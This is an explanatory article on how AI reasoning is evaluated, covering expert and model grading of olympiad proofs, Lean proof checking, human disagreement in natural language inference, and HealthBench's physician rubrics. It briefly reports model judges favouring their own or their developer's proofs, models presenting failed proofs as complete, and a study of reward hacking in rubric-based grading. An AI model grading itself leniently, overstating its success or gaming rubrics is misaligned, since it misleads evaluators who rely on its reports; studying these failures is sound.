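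For each failed attempt, the markers classified the first error as faulty logic, an unproven assumption, a wrong overall strategy, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. Models skipped crucial steps by calling them "trivial", or checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in Problem 5, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

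Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models, however, presented almost every attempt as a complete solution, so their claims of success did not help in deciding which proofs to trust.

Petrov and colleagues also asked three models to mark the same proofs, giving each one the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. Some of the average totals out of 42 were:

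| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

As a judge, o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also ranked QwQ first of all 11 models, although the experts had put QwQ near the bottom. The stronger model judges of the debate speeches, by contrast, were harsher than people but often ranked the speeches similarly. The marks from o4-mini were much closer to the experts', but it favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer, by 41.3%.

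### Later olympiads and better graders

The models' scores were soon out of date. In July 2025, a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO, equivalent to five complete solutions and enough to meet the gold-medal standard. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also met that standard.

Scores on six problems can vary a lot even when experts do the marking. On the same USAMO problems, o3 averaged 9.1 points in Petrov and colleagues' test and scored 22 in Luong and colleagues' test. The score of 22 probably comes from one attempt at each problem, since all the USAMO scores in that test are whole numbers. A single lucky attempt can add seven points. The two tests also used different prompts and markers.

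Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how closely expert markers agree. They made 48 flawed solutions to the USAMO problems by planting errors in correct ones, each meant to lose particular points, and had two experts mark them. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time, and their marks were within one point 85% of the time and within two points 94% of the time, so much of their disagreement was about how much credit a flawed proof deserves. Ospanov and colleagues cite a figure of about 90% agreement when contest markers only decide whether a solution is right or wrong.

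A measure of agreement on a 0–7 scale should treat a near miss more leniently than a large difference. Quadratic weighted kappa does this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)² o_ij / Σ(i − j)² e_ij

Here o_ij is the share of proofs to which one marker gave i points and the other gave j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts' marks had a weighted kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, and none agreed with the experts' marks that closely. The researchers improved the models' marking with a method that has a model write an argument for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly reassess the most plausible ones. Its weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than the best earlier method's.

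Luong and colleagues also built an automatic grader that marked proofs using a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its marks correlated highly with those of experts, but the team still relied on people for their main results. A model judge can save a lot of reading when proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, but evaluators still need experts to check that its marks are right.

### How a proof checker works

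Proof checkers avoid this problem by requiring the proof in a language that a program can check step by step. The most popular of these languages among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013. People or models can write definitions, statements and proofs in it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Lean's library, Mathlib, as the main reason for using it. Mathlib is a large collection of mathematics that Lean has already verified, so an author can build on existing theorems.

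A simple example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first writes the claim in Lean. In Mathlib, a number m is even if m = r + r for some r. The claim therefore means that if a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = t + t for some t.

The author then writes a proof, which must give a value for t and show that it works. Choosing t = r + s leaves the equation (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s) to prove, and the author can cite library theorems that allow the terms of a sum to be reordered. Lean's core program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from a basic rule, a definition or an earlier theorem. If the author mistakenly chose t = r + s + 1, the two sides would not be equal, and Lean would report an error.

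The proof of a famous theorem works the same way but has many more steps. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that the kernel is small and that other programs can recheck the proofs independently. This matters because no mathematician can personally verify every result their work depends on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

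Checking a proof this way requires no reference answer. Any valid proof passes, however unusual, and the same proof gets the same verdict each time. Longer proofs mainly need more computing power to check. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic took eleven days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, puts the code at 13 million lines. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and checking the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores.

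Open-ended reasoning need not be contested. A theorem can have many proofs that nobody anticipated, but people can settle whether each one is valid because they agree on the rules. Checking whether one sentence of ordinary language follows from another is harder because people first have to agree on what the sentences mean.

A checker omits some information a human marker would provide. It awards no partial credit, and Petrov and colleagues consider formal checking too harsh on mostly correct reasoning, since one small mistake can make a proof fail. A sound argument can also fail in Lean because it was translated poorly.

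On the other hand, a checker makes it easy to choose among many attempts. When OpenAI submitted solutions to First Proof, a set of research problems, people chose the best of a few attempts for some of the problems, so the result depended partly on human judgement. With a checker, a program can discard the failures instead. The successes then show what the whole search can find, but not how often a single attempt by the model would be right.

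### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse), according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

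According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. A human reader can easily miss a sign error in a long calculation, but the same error stops a formal proof from compiling. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many of the other unformalized manuscripts contain errors, because experts need much longer than a day to read them.

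Even when a manuscript comes with code, the code may prove something other than the main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the release and reports that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, though that is also an achievement. An evaluator who counted every paper with working code as a verified solution would therefore count too many.

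Later that month, OpenAI produced a Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the theorem states that the theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee, chaired by David Gross, to examine the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

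Douglas and colleagues compared the definitions and problem statements with standard usage in physics and mathematics, and compared the formal version with the informal one. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, much as proving that a number is odd does not prove that it is prime. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

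### What people still have to judge

Mistakes in a formal statement can be hard to see. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean code, under which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean includes 0 in the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles without error because the statement is meaningful, but Lean would reject any proof of it.

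The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for a person to read and correct. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, is much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in October 2026, and Xena estimates that a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions just to confirm what the formal statement means. Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if most errors in the definitions would make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. An error that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would still pass.

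Models now often write the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and proves it. A separate checker verifies each step, and human mathematicians then write an explanation. The checker can't detect an error in the translation, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

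Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a poor job would probably do lasting damage. Careless definitions are one risk, since every later theorem that uses a bad definition inherits the problem.

Passing a formal check also doesn't show that a result is important. Lean accepts a correct proof about the sum of two even numbers just as it accepts one of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician may value a proof for an idea that helps with other problems, and a proof of 13 million lines may be correct without giving readers one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its 722 manuscripts called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Experts can agree that every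 step of a proof is valid and still disagree about how much it adds to their field, as reviewers of AI research also do.

A checker also cannot determine who deserves credit. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its Yang–Mills construction rests. A similar dispute had arisen in August, when OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. The magazine's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) also quotes a critic, Fournier-Facio, who wants the company held to the same academic standards as other researchers. The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians issued in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, warned that AI companies were using published research without consent and bypassing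 peer review, according to the summary in The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

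## Does one sentence follow from another? Logic in ordinary language

A proof checker can only test statements already written in its language. Most reasoning happens in ordinary sentences, and a basic test of such reasoning is *natural language inference*. A person or a model reads a sentence called the premise, assumes it is true, and labels a second sentence, the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water. "The woman is outside" follows from this, so its label is *entailment*. "The woman is in her living room" is a *contradiction*. "The woman has brown hair" is *neutral*, because the premise leaves it open. Few people would dispute these labels, which come from the instructions Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) gave their raters in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*.

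Researchers began running public contests on this task in 2005, and two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI, later made it a standard test of language understanding. SNLI takes its premises from image captions, and MNLI from a wider range of text, including letters, fiction and telephone conversations. Five people labeled each item used to test models, and the majority's choice became the reference answer.

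### What a program can check

Logicians define "follows from" more strictly. An inference is formally valid if its form alone guarantees a true conclusion whenever the premises are true. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) give the example that "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall". The inference works with any other name and adjectives. In symbols, the premise is Tall(tom) ∧ Thin(tom), where ∧ means "and", and a program can confirm that Tall(tom) follows without any information about what "tall" or "thin" means.

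The same program would reject the step from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight". The translation is Thin(tom), therefore ¬Overweight(tom), where ¬ means "not". As far as the program knows, the two words could stand for "bearded" and "Norwegian", and Tom could be both. The inference becomes valid if the translator adds a rule that nobody is both thin and overweight:

∀x (Thin(x) → ¬Overweight(x))

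The program is right both times. The verdict changed because a person decided that the rule is part of what "thin" means.

Few people would object to that decision, but others are harder. Logicians usually translate "some" as "at least one", so "Some students managed to pass the exam" leaves open whether everyone passed. In conversation, people who hear this sentence normally conclude that some students failed. Linguists call this an *implicature*, something a speaker suggests without stating it. Translating "some" as "some but not all" changes the relation between the sentence and that conclusion from neutral to entailment, and the rules of logic don't determine which translation is right.

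Early systems that translated real sentences into logic gave disappointing results, and statistical models replaced them. Some later datasets use sentences that are easy to translate but less natural. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the style of one of them, FOLIO, "conspicuously stilted" and quote premises such as "Nothing that breathes is paper".

The organisers of the 2005 contest defined entailment informally. A premise entails a hypothesis if someone reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given common background knowledge. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, some linguists wanted more precise rules about how much world knowledge to allow and whether implicatures count. The language researcher Christopher Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and that models should learn the inferences people actually make. The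 field has mostly adopted Manning's approach, so a reference answer in these datasets records what most raters concluded.

### Pairs that divide careful readers

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of several thousand items. Their dataset is called ChaosNLI. The votes on three of its pairs, with the premises shortened, were:

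| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At sunrise, a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Some men go for a drink, and at the bar is a blonde with "a fabulous face and figure" | The men didn't appreciate the woman's figure | 0 | 44 | 56 |

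The answer for the first pair probably depends on background assumptions. A parachute normally brings people down safely, but "falling to safety" also suggests an escape from danger, and someone who glides at sunrise may be doing it for fun. In the third pair, readers have to decide whose admiration the premise expresses. If it is the men's, the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

The headphones example is difficult because people can disagree about how probable a conclusion must be to count as entailment. People who wear headphones are often listening to music, but they may be listening to a podcast or to nothing. Nie and colleagues told raters to choose entailment only if the statement was "definitely correct", and 93 of them chose neutral. The five people who first labelled this pair had favoured entailment by three to two, so a model that answered neutral would have been marked wrong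 against the original reference answer.

Readers can also disagree about what a word means. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found two groups who differed on whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful. Each group could translate its reading into logic and get a correct verdict from a program.

### Testing whether disagreement is noise

Careless raters can produce split votes too, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether carelessness explains the disagreement. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

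If a pair has one right rating and people's errors are random, the ratings should form a single hump. Two humps suggest two groups of readers. For each pair, the researchers fitted one curve with a single hump and another that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. A second hump that arose by chance would not help predict new ratings. In 20% of the pairs, they found a second hump with more than a fifth of the total weight. Most of the other pairs showed consensus around one value.

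Raters disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context. In a separate set of items, raters saw either two single words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Raters agreed that "boating" may or may not involve picnicking, for example, but split after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and longer passages are more tiring to read, which may have added to the variance. But tiredness should scatter the ratings without sorting them into camps, and the evidence for separate camps was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

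Nie and colleagues took stricter precautions against carelessness. Their raters had to pass a test of five easy items and a training round. About one in ten of the items they then labelled was a hidden check with a known answer, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75%. The raters still split, and the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These figures overstate the problem for the original datasets, because Nie and colleagues had picked items on which only three of the first five labellers agreed. The changed items make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from.

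They also had a second group of 100 people label 200 items from each dataset. The two groups' votes were distributed very similarly, which would be hard to explain if the labelers had been careless. Their majority labels still differed on 6% of the SNLI items and 14% of the MNLI items, since a few votes can change the majority when an item's votes are evenly split.

The accuracy of models from 2020 fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, much as the radiologists' scores had fallen on disputed X-rays. A model that gains a few points on disputed items may only be better at predicting which answer got the most votes.

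### Separating mistakes from different readings

Even when annotators' disagreement is repeatable, some of their labels can be mistakes. To find these, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four people with training in computational linguistics label 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. The annotators could give an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, each of them judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

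In one example, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum. One chose entailment, but in the second round all four annotators rejected the explanation for that label, including its author. The fourth chose contradiction but later withdrew it, although two of the others found it reasonable. Both withdrawn labels count as errors, so the definition of an error depends on whether annotators still stand by their own labels. It can therefore remove a reading that others would defend and keep a bad one that its author won't withdraw.

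The first round produced 878 distinct labels across the 500 items. On a second look, the annotators kept 749, so about 15% were errors. Their agreement on a scale similar to kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.50. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so many items still had more than one label that somebody stood by.

An unpopular label isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI raters had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. When they ranked the labels by how rarely the other annotators had endorsed the explanations, 47 of the bottom 100 were errors. Reading someone's reasons seems to find mistakes better than counting votes does, but it is much slower. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

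*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyses these data with a statistical model that separates the effects of the item, the annotator and the occasion. Annotators were about nine times as likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous items, but they were less likely to reject their own labels on those items later. Some pairs also accepted each other's explanations more often than the difficulty of the items or the annotators' general strictness would predict. Both results fit the idea that people have stable readings of their own, but they don't prove it, because two annotators who share a bad habit, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences, may also agree reliably. Four people are too few to represent readers in general.

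### Scoring against the readers' distribution

If legitimate readings differ, an evaluator can compare a model's probabilities with the whole distribution of labels. Suppose 60% of readers choose entailment, 35% neutral and 5% contradiction. Model A gives these labels probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and model B gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Both models give entailment the highest probability, so both are correct when scored against the majority label.

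A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of readers who chose label i and qᵢ is the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For model A, the calculation is:

| Label | Readers (p) | Model A (q) | p ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.29 |
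| Neutral | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| Contradiction | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 1.03 |

For model B, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. Nearly all of model A's divergence comes from assigning only 1% to a reading that more than a third of people hold. The result also depends on the direction of the comparison, and swapping p and q would give model A a divergence of 0.43.

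A low divergence does not show that a model understands the sentences. A program that ignored them and gave every label a probability of one third would score 0.27 on this pair, much better than model A. In 2020, Nie and colleagues tested nine models on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. The lowest average divergence among them was 0.67, while equal probabilities gave 0.36. The model with the lowest divergence was also the least accurate of the nine at predicting the majority label. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy alongside divergence and compare both with a blind guess.

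Real readers are also only a sample. The second group of 100 people diverged from the first by about 0.04, so a score close to that is the best an evaluator could reasonably expect on ChaosNLI. With four annotators per item, a label's share moves by 25 percentage points if one annotator changes their answer.

### Predicting disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements contest scores systems in this way. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which fifteen teams entered. It covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference, and used the first-round labels from VariErr NLI for the inference task. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator would choose, or both.

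The organisers dropped cross-entropy, the measure used in earlier editions, after research found that it behaved in counterintuitive ways. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus a term for how divided the readers are. A perfect prediction would therefore score 0.82 on the 60/35/5 pair but 0 on a unanimous pair. For the inference data, they used a version of the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Model A's distance is 0.38 + 0.34 + 0.04 = 0.76. If it raised entailment from 98% to 100%, the distance would only rise to 0.80, but the KL divergence would become infinite, because the model would have assigned zero probability to labels that some readers chose.

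On the inference data, two systems tied for first place at predicting the distribution of labels, with average distances of 0.23 and 0.31. Always predicting the most common distribution in the training data gave 0.60. One system had a language model write 128 explanations for each item and measured how much they conflicted. The other was a fairly small model trained on each annotator's labels separately. It also came first at predicting individual annotators' labels, with an error rate of 12%, compared with 35% for always giving the most frequent label.

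The leading systems for predicting individual annotators' labels also used the annotators' written explanations. An explanation can reveal a lot about the label, so these systems might do worse on sentence pairs that come without one. The test used the same four annotators as the training data, so a system could do well by learning those four people's habits. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the systems on new annotators.

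Better reasoning doesn't automatically help a model predict how people will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base and trained on problems with a single checkable answer. The models had to predict how people would divide over hate speech, emotions in text, and which of two chatbot answers was more helpful.

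On items where at least a third of people held the minority view, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of the comparisons. On a random sample of items, including many easy ones, they came closer in 62%. Asking the ordinary chat models to reason step by step also usually improved their predictions, so writing out the reasoning is probably not the problem in itself. Ni and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards a model for settling on one answer. They did not test natural language inference, and developers have since released much stronger models, so this result is only a reason to test current models on ChaosNLI.

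### Votes and validity

Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to treating any of these distributions as a standard of correct reasoning, a practice they call "entailment by democracy". Psychologists have documented many fallacies that most people commit, experts included, and a model could score well by copying them. Suppose the premise is "The street gets wet whenever it rains, and the street is wet now", and the hypothesis is "It has rained". If 60% of readers chose entailment, a model that predicted 60% would match the readers' judgments, but the inference would still be formally invalid, since someone may have washed the street.

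Supporters of these distributions can reply that natural language inference was never meant to test formal validity. Its working definition is based on what a reader would take to be most likely true, and rain may well be the most likely reason for a wet street, so by that definition the 60% made a reasonable guess. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that votes are suitable evidence for how people use language. The dispute is then about what an evaluator can conclude from the score. Agreement with readers is good evidence that a model will notice when a sentence in a contract or a set of instructions is likely to divide them, but poor evidence that the model reasons correctly.

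The reply works less well if people misapply the standard they were given. A reader who was told to choose entailment only for what is definitely correct, but chose it for the wet street, made a mistake even if most others did the same. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators to review their explanations, which would catch some of these mistakes, but not a fallacy that still seems right on a second look.

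*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes detecting ambiguity. A system would first write out the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence and then judge the inference for each. "At least one student passed" and "some but not all students passed" would get different labels, and both could be correct. This should help when people disagree because they read the words differently. It would help less with the example of the woman with headphones, where readers may picture the same scene and still disagree about how sure they need to be.

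### Tests that fix the meaning in advance

Another option is to leave nothing for readers to interpret. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generate the logical structure of a puzzle and then put it into words. In one puzzle, Alice says that the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. The puzzle states that witnesses should be believed unless there is testimony that they are lying. Dan's testimony defeats Charlie's, but nobody challenges Bob, so the answer is that Alice should not be believed. A program can generate endless puzzles like this, each with its answer. The answer depends on the stated rule, though, because without it a careful reader might ask whether Bob is more trustworthy than Alice.

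The problems in ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, use abstract symbols instead of ordinary words. Models must write proofs, check them, or fill in missing steps, in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A program marks the result and reports the first real error. It tolerates small slips of notation, so a model with a good plan doesn't fail because of a misplaced symbol.

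The researchers tested 24 models on 15 tasks. The scores separated models that looked almost equal on a test of final answers:

| Model | MATH 500 (final answers) | One ProofGrid proof-writing task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |

When the ProofGrid paper appeared in April 2026, no model could solve the hardest tasks, though stronger models have come out since. Nobody needs to vote on whether a ProofGrid proof is valid, because the benchmark leaves out the translation from ordinary language. A model with a perfect score might still interpret "some students passed" differently from most people.

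The exact marking also lets researchers compare a model with itself. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models, including the best they tested, often wrote proofs containing a faulty step, then correctly rejected the same step when given it alone. A score for proof writing is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will judge individual inferences, even when both tests use the same logic and exact marking.

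## Medical advice marked against physicians' criteria: HealthBench

Someone who asks a chatbot about a feverish child needs an answer in ordinary language, and a program can't mark that as exactly as it can mark a ProofGrid proof. But doctors agree on much of what a good answer should include, so evaluators can ask them to write it down in advance as a rubric. Researchers also use rubrics to rate philosophical arguments and the even-handedness of political answers.

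OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical test of this kind, in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries and that it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. The conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

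### From an answer to a score

A rubric replaces one large question, how good an answer is, with many small ones that a judge can answer yes or no. Each criterion describes something an answer might do and carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points go to things a good answer should do, and negative points to things it should avoid. A model judge (OpenAI uses GPT-4.1) decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is then

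score = (total points of the criteria the answer meets) / (total points of the positive criteria)

Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has had a fever for three days and is now hard to wake. An invented rubric with four criteria might give this result:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get emergency care now | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Asks about a rash, a stiff neck or trouble breathing | +5 | No | 0 |
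| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Gives a dose of medicine without asking the child's weight | −6 | Yes | −6 |
| Total | | | 4 |

The positive criteria add up to 15, so the answer scores 4/15, or 27%. Without the dose, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%. Because each criterion is marked separately, a developer can see that the dose lowered the score, which a single overall mark would not show.

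The score also depends on the weights. If the physicians had given 5 points for plain language and 3 for the follow-up question, the same answer would have scored 6/15, or 40%. The weights are judgements, even when physicians can give good reasons for them.

Real rubrics are longer. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, report an average of 11.45 criteria per question. Across 5,000 conversations, that would come to about 57,000 criteria, counting each one every time it appears. Most are specific to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. At least two physicians validated each use of a consensus criterion.

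### How often physicians agree

OpenAI tested its judge by having physicians apply the consensus criteria themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged nearly every case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

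The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) is a little under 0.4, which is modest for experts answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

Physicians disagreed most often about whether an answer had asked for the context it needed (30.0% of cases). They split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 19.2% of cases about how an answer expressed uncertainty. Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so a few harsh or lenient markers don't explain the disagreement.

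Missing information is a better explanation. When the conversation left out relevant facts or used ambiguous wording, physicians split on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when it contained no such uncertainty. Questions on which medicine has no clear answer produced almost no extra disagreement (13.4%), perhaps because doctors can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Clearer conversations might raise agreement, though probably not by much, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician marked the same case twice, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the rest was carelessness.

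### How well model judges agree with physicians

The usual measure here is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but score only about 0.44 on macro F1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme.

Another model, Gemma-4-31B, did about as well. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way of building medical language models, reports 0.698 for Gemma and 0.672 for the physicians. The higher figure may show only that Gemma is more consistent than the average physician.

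Two judges can also agree with physicians about equally well and still give different scores. Gemma's score for one OpenAI model on the consensus criteria was 6.4 points below OpenAI's published result, although Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for particular conversations. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams ran the model. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only when the same judge marked them. The physicians' judgements cover only the consensus criteria, so they are weaker evidence of how well any judge applies the thousands of others.

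### What can sway a model judge

A HealthBench judge marks one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't affect its marks. Bias towards its own developer's models, which o4-mini showed when marking proofs, is harder to rule out, since HealthBench's standard judge is also an OpenAI model. Deciding whether an answer mentions a stiff neck probably leaves less room for this bias than marking a whole proof out of seven.

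Judges can also give credit for something an answer doesn't contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on medical questions. GPT-5 gave credit where the majority did not in 4.4% of its judgements, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3%, and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in 37.1%. These figures measure disagreement with a panel of models rather than with doctors, but the panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other.

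Mahmoud and colleagues then examined 53,447 cases in which a judge had given credit that all three panel members refused. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer did only one. In about a fifth, the answer discussed the right topic without making the required point. In others, the judge inferred a statement that the answer never made. A fluent answer that touches on every relevant topic could earn a lot of credit in these ways.

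### Length and current scores

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. They may also be more useful, but a developer could raise a model's score by making it write more. OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains points. The penalty for each extra 500 characters is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on a harder subset called HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' own uses of AI.

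The length adjustment can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 1,700. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores of 41 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25 for KMed-31B. Removing the adjustment from these scores would put KMed-31B ahead by about 42 to 39. The score also depends on the chosen size of the penalty, which can lower the score of an answer that needed to be long.

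OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these length-adjusted scores, as corrected in September 2026:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard is about eight points lower than the score in the KMed report. This is another reason to compare models only within one team's results.

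The original HealthBench now barely separates these models. Without the length adjustment, Astra scores 56.9, lower than the 59.8 that OpenAI reported for its o3 model in 2025. OpenAI believes the test is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that flaws in the criteria and the marking leave little room for a better model to score higher. A model that scores 58 may therefore have lost some of the other 42 points because of these flaws rather than bad advice.

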